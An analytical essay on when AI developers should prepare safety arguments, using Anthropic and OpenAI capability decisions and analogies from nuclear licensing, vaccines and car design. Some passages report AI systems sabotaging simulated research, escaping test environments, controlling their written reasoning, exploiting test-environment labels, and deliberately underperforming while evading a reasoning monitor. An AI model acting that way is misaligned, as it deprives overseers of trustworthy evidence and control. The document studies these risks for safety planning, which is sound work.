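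| Second multi-step virology task | Same | 0.72 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing viral DNA that would evade screening by suppliers | One complete success | None |

One virology score was above the threshold, while the score on the knowledge questions was far below it. The planning trial's result was just inside the acceptable range, but its groups had only eight to ten people. Participants without Claude averaged 25% and those with it averaged 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. If the first group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, which is outside the range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio in the same trial had been 1.53, so the new model was clearly stronger, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

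Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. Without those protections, it would have had to keep testing before release or make a difficult judgment while the launch waited. Instead, it released the model with them in May 2025, said it had not established that the model required them, and kept evaluating it.

Anthropic still had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up. This was much easier. A biosecurity expert who spent two days with the model found it about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a long way from the ASL-4 threshold. So a company that prepares for a high level still relies on an inability argument, but for a threshold the model is further from.

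If the evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic could remove or adjust the protections and go back to ASL-2. The classifiers would be the obvious protection to switch off, since they cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users. The company could not get back the staff time it had spent. But releasing a model under protections that are too weak is harder to undo. A company can add classifiers later, but it cannot recover stolen weights or take back advice the model has already given.

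### OpenAI's planning for High

OpenAI did much the same for biology. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach High in that field, meaning that they could meaningfully help novices trying to create biological or chemical threats. The company did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on models below High, such as o3, and had used the experience to improve its detection systems and human review process.

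About a month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that it met the definition. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised the ChatGPT Agent decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

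In cybersecurity, the warning was a sudden rise in test scores. GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI rated the November model below High but expected others to cross the threshold soon. On 10 December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning and evaluating as though every new model could reach High.

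OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High, so strictly speaking the company over-prepared for that release. The preparation was useful for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the December announcement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. A model must pass all three to be High, but passing does not prove that it is. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer rule that level out.

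GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag exercises, the kind of test that had prompted the planning. It improved slightly, from 87% to 90%, at finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. A large improvement in simulated attacks on whole networks made the difference. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of those scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had correctly forecast that a High model might be close, but it would have been hard to predict from capture-the-flag scores alone which model that would be.

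The GPT-5.3-Codex system card says OpenAI's cyber safeguards took months of intensive work. If OpenAI had started only when the model passed the tests, it would probably have had to delay the release for months. In the same system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, reported that the model was much better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI research in simulated tasks. Apollo warned that such gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability.

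OpenAI may still have over-prepared for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model and found that it completed none of a set of realistic multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* therefore describes the High rating as conservative. But OpenAI would soon have needed the preparation anyway. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

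These cases are good evidence that a company can prepare for a high forecast and still release models quickly, but weaker evidence that it should always do so. Capability was rising fast in both fields, so each company soon had a use for what it had built. In a slower period, more of this preparation would be wasted, and a company that prepared for a leap that never came would have little reason to publish an account of it. There is also less evidence about the last step, relaxing the protections. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, and a year later it was still applying that rating to much stronger models.

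### Approving a nuclear site before choosing the reactor

American nuclear regulation includes a procedure similar to planning for a high forecast. Under the old licensing process, according to Idaho National Laboratory, a power company had to spend a lot of time and money before it could settle whether a site was suitable. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced the early site permit, which a company can obtain well before it decides to build. But a plant's effects on its surroundings depend on the reactor, and the company may not have chosen one yet.

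The applicant can get round this with a plant parameter envelope. It draws up a worksheet with a row for each relevant quantity and a column for each design it is considering, then takes the most demanding value in every row. If one reactor is taller and another needs more cooling water, the envelope combines the height of the first with the water use of the second. NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, calls the result a surrogate facility. Nobody intends to build it, but its demands on the site are at least as great as those of any design under consideration.

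The NRC reviews the site against these bounding values. Once the company picks a reactor, it checks whether the design fits inside the envelope. If the design fits, the questions about the site are as settled as if the company had named the reactor at the start, according to NEI's guidance.

Terefenko's *Applying The Plant Parameter Envelope to New Nuclear Facilities* lists four American site applications that used the method, as well as an environmental assessment for Darlington in Canada. The NRC published its own guidance in *Regulatory Guide 4.27* (2023). It has since extended the idea to new reactors in general, making environmental findings in advance that depend on a project staying within stated values.

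An AI company could treat some of its preparation in the same way. Its computer security, approval of staff access and systems for monitoring customers depend only loosely on what a particular model can do, so the company could build them for the most demanding model it is considering and ask outsiders to review them before training ends.

The comparison fails in several ways, though. A power company takes its bounding values from vendors' information about a few known designs, and if its preferred reactor doesn't fit them, it can choose another or ask for a further review. An AI developer has only a forecast, and the model's capabilities may exceed whatever quantile it picked. The developer also can't read those capabilities off a specification, and the results of the tests it uses instead can be as ambiguous as they were for Claude Opus 4.

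A site permit also covers much less than a safety case, because the NRC still has to review the reactor itself. The envelope therefore lets a company finish the easier part early, whereas an AI company preparing for a high forecast has to start with the hardest part. And a site that can supply a reactor needing a lot of water can also supply one that needs less, but an argument for a very capable model may not cover a weaker one.

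### Whether the percentile is arbitrary

Critics can reasonably ask why a company should prepare for the 90th percentile rather than the 80th or the 99th. The newsvendor rule gives an answer only if the company knows how much worse it is to prepare too little than too much. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe from this kind of misuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a percentile for the decisions described above. They asked whether they could rule out the higher level, which leaves open how much evidence is enough. Claude Opus 4's result on the planning trial, taken alone, was within the acceptable range, and a less cautious company could have stressed it.

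But a company has to pick a percentile of its forecast whichever plan it chooses. Preparing for the median makes sense only if under-preparing is no worse than over-preparing.

The exact percentile often doesn't matter. In the March forecast, every percentile above the 55th and up to the 90th leads to preparing for High. A company would therefore prepare for High whether it thought a shortfall was one and a half times or eight times as bad as over-preparing. The choice does matter above the 90th percentile, and this is a difficulty because many people would say that a catastrophe is far more than nine times as bad as some wasted work.

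A company can at least decide beforehand which results will count. OpenAI did this by setting thresholds on its three cyber tests, although it also added scenarios to one of the tests for GPT-5.3-Codex. Thresholds set early are no less arbitrary, but they are harder to adjust after a disappointing result.

### When there is no argument to prepare

A harder objection to answer is that a company may have nothing to prepare at the highest capability levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy had a threshold, ASL-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic expected risks at that level to be very high by default and thought it would need much stronger safeguards, but it had not worked out what they would be. ASL-3 security did not cover states that specifically targeted the company, because Anthropic assumed that a model at that level would not add much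 to what such states could already do. That assumption becomes less plausible as models improve.

If the 95th percentile of a forecast falls at a level like this, nobody can follow the instruction to prepare the right argument. The company can fund research, but the research may not succeed in time. It could also train a smaller model so that the forecast no longer reaches that level, but it would give up some useful capability as well.

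Defenders of high forecasts can reply that it is better to discover the gap in March than in August. They can also propose a more modest rule, under which the company prepares for the highest level it knows how to handle and commits in advance to holding back any model that might exceed it. Anthropic did something close to this with Opus 4, since it had ASL-3 ready and had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

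The modest rule works well as long as the finished model is clearly below the next threshold. OpenAI could not say that GPT-6 Astra was clearly below it, less than eight months after announcing that it was planning for High.

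## The case for preparing several arguments at once

A company that prepares only one argument may find that the finished model needs a different one. The prepared argument may also fail, because outsiders keep breaking the safeguards or reviewers find the evidence of trustworthiness unconvincing. The earlier worked example left out this second risk by assuming that the company finishes any argument it pays for, which nobody can guarantee, least of all for trustworthiness. Preparing a second argument gives the company a fallback in both cases.

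### Parallel research

In the 1950s, the US Air Force had to decide how many competing projects to run towards the same goal. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memo for the research institute RAND, Nelson (1959) thought the case for running several was clearest when the technical advance was large, engineers were very unsure which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. He also thought it mattered whether early work could remove much of the uncertainty, because the Air Force could then drop the weaker projects before spending most of the money.

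Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that backing more approaches is worthwhile when each is less likely to succeed and when success is more valuable.

Safety arguments meet these conditions fairly well. A convincing trustworthiness argument would be a large advance, and nobody knows which method will produce one. A developer can prototype an argument by outlining it, listing the ways the model could cause harm, and running some trial tests on an older model. This costs much less than leaving a finished model idle for months.

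Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out how far to take this. In their basic model, a designer has $N$ candidate designs, exactly one of which is right. Each test costs $c$, and each round of waiting for results costs $c_\tau$. If she tests the candidates one at a time, she can stop as soon as she finds the right one, which saves tests. If she tests them all at once, she saves time. She should test everything at once if

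$$\frac{c}{c_\tau} \le \frac{1}{N},$$

and one at a time if the ratio is above $(N+1)/2$. In between, she should test in batches, starting with the likeliest candidates. With three candidates, she should therefore test them all at once if a round of waiting costs at least three times as much as a test.

In the worked example, the idle weeks cost the company 6 to 20 times as much as preparing the argument. If the three arguments had been equally likely to be the right one, preparing all of them would have been the cheapest plan without a checkpoint. It wasn't the cheapest in the example because there was only a 10% chance that the model would need the trustworthiness argument.

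But Loch and colleagues also found that parallel testing becomes less attractive when tests are imperfect, as tests of safety arguments certainly are. And a company with three safety arguments can't be sure that one of them will work, as the designer in their study can.

### Keeping several designs open

Toyota became known for developing many designs at once. *The Second Toyota Paradox*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1995, described how its engineers delayed decisions, gave suppliers only partial information and ordered what could look like an absurd number of prototypes, yet still developed cars unusually fast.

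*Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering*, a follow-up article in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains how this works. Toyota's stylists typically make five to ten small clay models of a car, then two full-size ones, before settling on a final design. Meanwhile, body engineers work out the structure for more than one of the options. Each group commits to staying within the range of designs it has announced, so that other groups can safely start work. One Toyota supplier made 10 to 20 different exhaust systems for the first prototype of a car, whereas suppliers to Nissan and Chrysler made one. Body design took several months less on average at Toyota than at Chrysler, where engineers studied only the most likely design in depth and then kept revising it.

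This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because Toyota differed from Chrysler in many other ways, including the technical expertise of its managers. The researchers also said that their most striking examples from 1995 were extremes, and that they had studied a mature product built with proven technology. Safeguards against misuse are starting to resemble such a product, but trustworthiness arguments are not.

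A German car maker faced a problem closer to the AI company's. *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) reports a four-month study of its engineers, who started work on parts before colleagues had settled the details. One team did not know whether the car would include a component that affected the layout of the whole engine compartment. If the team assumed it would not and was wrong, the launch would be late. So the team designed the compartment both with and without the component, at a cost of several million euros. By the time management decided, the layout was about two-thirds complete, and the team had the right design under way.

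The team could do this because there were only two possible answers. The engineers designing the air intake could not, because the engine next to it might take any of a continuous range of shapes. Noise, vibration, the order of assembly and later maintenance also caused problems, and three air-intake parts went through 18 design changes in total. The project manager's rule of thumb was that the same change cost ten times as much in each successive phase.

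Terwiesch and colleagues concluded that working on several outcomes at once requires a short list of well-defined ones. An AI company choosing among three kinds of safety argument has a short list, but not all of them are well defined. In particular, a company might prepare a trustworthiness argument and find that it prepared the wrong version.

### Building vaccine factories before the trial results

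Vaccine makers normally wait for trial results before they build large factories. In 2020, waiting meant prolonging a pandemic that was reducing world output by about $500bn a month. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, argued that governments should pay for factories for many vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and accept that some of the money would go to waste. They estimated when countries would finish vaccinating under different levels of early investment:

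| Early investment | World finishes | US finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | September 2022 | October 2021 |
| What governments actually did | June 2022 | July 2021 |
| What the researchers recommended | October 2021 | March 2021 |

The researchers estimated that the recommended investment would bring the world $1.14 trillion more in benefits than the actual one. These are model estimates from early 2021, but even if they are several times too high, the benefit is far larger than the likely cost. Even so, in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), one of the researchers recalled meeting "sticker shock" everywhere after advising rich countries to invest $100bn or more.

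Vaccine makers would not have built this much capacity on their own. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that raising the world's capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society but about $30 billion in revenue to the companies, which is less than 2% as much. They recommended that governments pay most of the cost of new capacity up front. Companies would cover the rest, which would discourage those with no realistic chance of success from applying. A government that wanted AI companies to prepare backup safety arguments could split the cost in a similar way.

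The comparison with vaccines is limited because developers knew what a vaccine had to do, whereas an AI company may not know which argument its model will need. Clinical trials also show whether a vaccine works more clearly than any existing test shows whether a safety argument is sound.

Several vaccines turned out to work, so spreading the money over many of them mattered less than expected. The researchers wrote that this might have been luck, or that they might have underestimated the chance of success or how strongly the vaccines' results were correlated.

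### Arguments that fail together

A backup is worth less if it would fail for the same reasons as the original. To account for this, Ahuja and colleagues considered four kinds of problem that could make a vaccine fail: those affecting every vaccine against the virus, every vaccine using the same general technology, every vaccine using the same version of that technology, or only that vaccine. In August 2020, they put the chances of avoiding these problems at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 for a vaccine in final-stage trials that used an established technology. Its overall chance of success was the product of these, or about 29%.

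On these numbers, adding an equally promising vaccine raises the chance that at least one works to 48% if it is based on a different technology, but only to 43% if it uses the same version of the same technology.

Safety arguments can share weaknesses. A company might rely on the same tests to show what its model can do and what it would choose to do. If the model can recognise those tests and behave differently in them, both the inability argument and the trustworthiness argument are weakened.

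A short calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose a company is preparing a trustworthiness argument that has a 40% chance of failing. For this model, a safeguards argument would also do, and preparing one costs $20m. If the company ends up with neither, the delay costs it $200m. The safeguards argument helps only if it works and the trustworthiness argument doesn't. Let $r$ be the chance that the safeguards argument fails, given that the trustworthiness argument has failed. Then the safeguards argument is worth

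$$V = 0.4 \times (1-r) \times 200 = 80\,(1-r)$$

in millions of dollars, before subtracting its cost.

| Chance that safeguards fail if trustworthiness fails ($r$) | Chance that both fail | Value of adding safeguards ($m) | Value minus cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 48 | 28 |
| 50% | 20% | 40 | 20 |
| 75% | 30% | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 36% | 8 | −12 |
| 100% | 40% | 0 | −20 |

If the safeguards argument also has a 40% chance of failing overall, the top row shows the case where the two arguments fail independently, and the company gains $28m by preparing both. If they always fail together, preparing both wastes $20m.

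A small overlap between the arguments is enough to move from the top of the table to the middle. Suppose both arguments depend on the same assumption, and each still has a 60% chance of working overall. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, $r$ is 50%. If that chance is 28%, $r$ is 75% and the company gains nothing from the backup.

A larger loss makes the overlap less important. If having neither argument would cost $1bn, as it might once the company counts harm to other people, the safeguards argument would be worth its $20m cost unless $r$ was above 95%.

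### Anthropic's three sketches

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in November 2024, presents three outlines of a safety case for a model much more capable than those of the time. In these sketches, the developer can no longer rule out that its model could help cause a catastrophe or commit sabotage, such as hiding its abilities during tests or undermining the people overseeing it.

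One sketch relies on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The developer identifies internal patterns linked to deception or harmful plans, and checks whether they appear while the model is in use. Another relies on control, where the developer assumes the model may be hostile and prevents serious harm by monitoring it and limiting where it works. The last relies on incentives, where the developer tries to show that a stage of training did not reward the model for deceiving people.

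Grosse thought that none of the three arguments fully succeeded, and expected a real safety case to combine them. Their weaknesses are partly different, which makes them useful as backups for one another. One argument looks for a pattern linked to harmful plans, but that pattern might also appear when the model writes about a fictional villain. The argument from control fails if someone steals the model. The incentives analysis covers only one stage of training and assumes that the model was not already consistently deceptive.

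But the sketches also overlap. In both the interpretability and control sketches, the developer checks its methods on models that testers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If real misbehaviour arises in some other way, both arguments lose support. The control sketch may also depend on the incentives analysis to show that the monitoring system is trustworthy.

Partial arguments can also support each other. Grosse wrote the risk as

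$$P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{misaligned}).$$

Suppose evidence of trustworthiness lowers the first probability to 5%, and safeguards lower the second to 2%. The risk is then 0.1%, which is lower than either argument would achieve alone. The company has to estimate the 2% for a model that is working against the safeguards, because the figure only matters in that case.

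Anthropic's first full attempt at such a case was less tidy than the sketches. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, a 60-page document covering nine pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that the usual division into capability, alignment and control was inadequate even for current models, and that working with real uses of the model revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The framework around the sketches also changed in 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out capability thresholds and corresponding protections as recommendations to the whole industry.

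This weakens the insurance case in one respect, because a company can't count on having three complete arguments to choose from. But if the final case is likely to need parts of each, the company has another reason to start working on all of them.

### Sharing work and dropping an argument

Preparing three arguments doesn't necessarily take three times as much work as preparing one. All of Grosse's sketches start from the same list of ways a model could commit sabotage, and they share precautions for testing. The developer reads transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model was really trying, and compares models of different sizes, because a sudden drop in a larger model's score could mean that it is hiding its ability.

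Security work, which Anthropic kept separate from its misuse safeguards under ASL-3, supports every argument that depends on the company keeping possession of its model. Loch and colleagues point to a related saving in product design, where a modular product costs much less to test than one whose parts all depend on each other.

However, arguments that share parts can fail together. In the example above, suppose that reusing tests halves the cost of the safeguards argument to $10m but raises $r$ from 50% to 80%. The net value then falls from $20m to $6m. The company should share computer systems, lists of threats and testing tools freely, but it should be much more careful about relying on the same evidence twice. It also has to keep some measurements out of training, because a good result is only weak evidence if the model was trained to do well on that measurement.

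The company also needs a rule for dropping an argument. At each review, it can update its probabilities and compare the expected benefit with the money it has yet to spend. It should continue with a backup only if

$$P(\text{main fails}) \times P(\text{backup works} \mid \text{main fails}) \times \text{loss} > \text{remaining cost}.$$

Suppose the company has spent $5m of the $20m on safeguards when early reviews of the trustworthiness evidence cut the chance that the trustworthiness argument fails from 40% to 5%. The safeguards argument is now worth at most 0.05 × $200m = $10m, which is less than the remaining $15m, so the company should stop preparing it. If the chance is still 40%, the company should stop only if the safeguards argument would work in fewer than about 19% of the cases where the trustworthiness argument fails.

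Early tests can also make the backup cheaper. If tests costing the first $5m reliably show whether the safeguards argument will work, the company spends the other $15m only 60% of the time. The expected cost falls from $20m to $14m ($5m + 0.6 × $15m).

The company should set the review dates and the rule in advance, because each team will probably want to continue its own work. At Toyota, a chief engineer decides how quickly to narrow the options and settles disagreements between departments. An AI company could give a similar role to someone outside the competing teams.

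### When there are too few experts

The worked example assumed that the company could hire enough people for all three arguments. Suppose instead that it has ten specialists and 40 weeks, and each argument takes 200 specialist-weeks. If the specialists divide their time evenly, they finish all three arguments in week 60, which is 20 weeks too late. If they work on one argument at a time, they finish the first in week 20 and the second in week 40.

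But the company can split its specialists across all three arguments at first and then move them all to one. Suppose the first tenth of the work on each argument shows which one to finish. The specialists spend six weeks on all three and then complete the best one by week 24. That is four weeks later than if they had guessed right at the start, but 16 weeks earlier than if they had finished one wrong argument first. If the early results aren't informative, the company has lost a few weeks and still has to guess.

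Specialists are not fully interchangeable. A security engineer may be of little use to an interpretability team, so moving the engineer off safeguards would not speed up the trustworthiness argument much. The more serious shortage may be of people who can assemble and review a whole case. According to Bowman, the Opus 4 report took six months and needed information from hundreds of people.

Vaccine planners had a similar worry, since many experts believed manufacturing faced hard limits on how fast it could grow. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that early investment would bring the world roughly twice the net benefit if supply could expand easily, and recommended building up supply chains between pandemics. An AI company can train reviewers and improve its tests between models, but if its forecast changes in March, it can't do much of that by September. It may then have enough people to explore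 three arguments but finish only one.

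## The case for waiting for checkpoint evidence

A company that can finish only one argument wants to know which one it needs before it commits its specialists. The best way to find out is to test a checkpoint of the model itself, because a forecast relies on earlier models. Any work the company does before that test may go into an argument it won't need.

Capability can also rise unevenly across domains, which makes it hard to forecast. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But the two models scored almost the same (0.528 and 0.529) on a biology test that involved predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI research. A forecaster who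 expected similar gains in every domain would have prepared too much for biology or too little for cybersecurity.

Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September. OpenAI rated both High and released them with the safeguards it already had for GPT-5.6. If it had prepared a Critical-level argument for every GPT-6 model, it would have done more than it needed to for two of the three, though it could have guessed that the cheaper models would be weaker.

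### Where to put the trigger

A company that waits has to test often and react before the model reaches the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a template for developers who are still behind the frontier. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, the developer begins with cheap benchmarks and sets its alarm scores well below those of human experts and leading models. Once a model passes any of these scores, the developer runs much more thorough tests. It repeats them at least every six months, and also whenever effective compute grows fourfold. (Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods.)

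Before each increase in scale, the METR developer also has to persuade an outside reviewer that the next round of training will not take the model past a threshold the developer isn't ready for. The developer halts development if, within four weeks of starting the thorough tests, it cannot confirm that its security is good enough. METR warns that these later measures may not be enough for the most advanced companies.

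Anthropic's earlier policies, starting with its first in 2023, used similar intervals, with tests for dangerous capabilities repeated as computing power increased. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month. Staff also forecast informally how much the scores would rise before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the company could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before its protections were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer uses these intervals and is organised around Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) had said it would publish every three to six months.

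To place a trigger, a company has to consider the worst case, in which the model passes the trigger just after a test. The company notices only at the next test, then needs time to run it and decide, and then needs the full lead time to prepare the argument. The model keeps improving throughout. Let $T$ be the threshold score, $g$ the fastest plausible growth per week, $\Delta$ the number of weeks between tests, $\tau$ the weeks needed to run a test and decide, $L$ the lead time, and $e$ the amount by which the test might understate the model's ability. The trigger should then be no higher than

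$$T - g\,(\Delta + \tau + L) - e.$$

Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 out of 100, the company tests every four weeks, and each test and decision takes one week. Leaving out $e$, the triggers are:

| Growth (points per week) | Lead time (weeks) | Margin (points) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 44 | 36 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | None possible |

In the last row, the trigger would have to be below zero, so the company must start before it has any test results. There is a similar limit on the checkpoint's date. Because the test and decision take time too, the checkpoint has to come by $D - L - \tau$, where $D$ is the date the argument is due. $D$ is the release date for protections due at release, but for a Critical model, which needs protections during development, it is the day the model crosses the threshold, which could be months earlier.

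Growth can be fast enough to make this a real problem. The jump in OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores in 2025, from 27% to 76% in three months, works out at about 16 points a month. At that rate, a six-month lead time would need a margin of 98 points on a 100-point test. (Those scores came from successive models, and no model could keep improving that fast on the same test for long.)

Anthropic's 2025 intervals would also have needed a wide margin. With up to six months between full tests, a month to decide and a six-month lead time, 13 months could pass between a model reaching the trigger and the argument being ready. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, for example, it would grow about twelvefold in that time. Anthropic would then have to set the trigger at about one-twelfth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to reach the threshold.

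A low trigger causes more false alarms, because the company will start work for every model that scores 30, including the many that will never get near 80. As lead times get longer, waiting for a trigger becomes hard to distinguish from preparing for a high forecast. The company still needs to forecast $g$, although predicting a few months of growth from a measured starting point should be easier than predicting the finished model's score before training begins.

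### Starting on unfinished information

A company can start some of the work now and leave the rest until the checkpoint. Like the German car maker's engineers, it can begin a later task before an earlier one is finished. Careless overlapping can raise costs and make the product worse, so Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, did not settle for the usual advice to overlap such tasks as much as possible.

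*Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* illustrates its model with a mould. Engineers can save time by making the mould from a preliminary design, but if the design changes, they have to revise the mould or make a new one. Starting early works best when the early information settles quickly (fast evolution) and a change to it would cause little rework in the later task (low sensitivity).

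For a safety argument, the early information is the model's capability, which may not settle until late in training. The company should therefore start with tasks that would need little rework:

| Task | If capability differs from the forecast | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Securing computers and isolating test environments | Little changes | Before the checkpoint |
| Building monitoring systems | The company adjusts settings and coverage | Before the checkpoint |
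| Attacking the safeguards to find weaknesses | The company repeats the attacks on the new model | Practise on an older model, repeat near the end |
| Training activation classifiers, which look for signs of harmful output in a model's internal activity | The company retrains them | After a late checkpoint |

The last task has to wait because patterns of internal activity differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one.

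If a company starts a task $s$ weeks early and has a probability $p$ of needing $r$ weeks of rework, it expects to gain $s - pr$ weeks. For example, if it starts a monitoring system eight weeks early, with a 40% chance of five weeks' rework, it gains six weeks on average. If it starts a classifier eight weeks early and will certainly have to redo all the work, it gains no time and pays for the work twice.

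### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability and paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

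The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that summer had a different cause, the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. But the August finding also slowed work. On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold and was moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

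OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

In another test, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no technical help. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

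OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that demonstrates a flaw), while the version for approved defenders completed 92%. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems.

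Four weeks from warning to release looks like a success for waiting, but much of the work was older. OpenAI has not dated every item, but its documents suggest roughly this division:

| Part of the argument | In place by 7 August | Added or extended by 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Refusal training, classifiers and detection of abusive accounts, improved with each launch since February | More attacks on the safeguards, limited access to advanced abilities |
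| Security | Stronger isolation and network controls, begun after the Hugging Face incident | The strictest controls for all work with Astra, encrypted checkpoints |
| Monitoring | Reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models use tools | All use of Astra with tools, including by customers |
| Alignment | Long-running research on training, from pretraining data onwards | New tests of whether Astra respects restrictions |

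Most of what OpenAI added extended something it already had. For example, it based the monitoring system for customers on the one it used internally. The company had been planning for High models since the previous December, and its earlier cyber safeguards had taken months to build. Astra is therefore good evidence that a company can wait for a checkpoint before doing the last part of the work, but weak evidence that it can wait for one before starting.

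The short schedule also limited outside review. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two. It saw little misbehaviour but did not consider this substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had so little time. AISI also ran short of time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra carries out long tasks. The lead time for a safety argument includes review, so by that measure part of the argument for Astra was not ready.

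In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) asked whether the warning had come too late. Over three weeks, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times. Safeguards had been deliberately lowered, but the escapes are still a reason to worry about developing an even more capable model in similar environments. Astra had presumably been near the Critical level for some time before the August tests, under weaker controls than OpenAI later thought necessary.

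### What a checkpoint can miss

A model can gain abilities after its last checkpoint test. OpenAI reports that Astra's control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, rose especially during reinforcement learning. By the end, AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such control makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of what a model is doing. A company that had tested an early checkpoint and built its safeguards around reading that reasoning might have discovered the change too late.

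Outsiders can also add abilities. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic allowed some margin for improvements that customers or thieves might make to a model in the months after testing, but it admitted that the size of these improvements was very hard to estimate.

Safety training can hide a model's abilities from a test. On one set of questions about the practical skills needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI used as a warning level. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score was 90%. The true figure is probably in between, so a company that looked only at the first score could miss its trigger. Testing a version of the model without refusal training can reduce this problem.

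Checkpoint tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. In a protein-binding test, some of OpenAI's checkpoints worked out from a label left in the test environment that each question had only one right answer, which made the questions easier. OpenAI found the problem only by reading transcripts.

More seriously, a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong.

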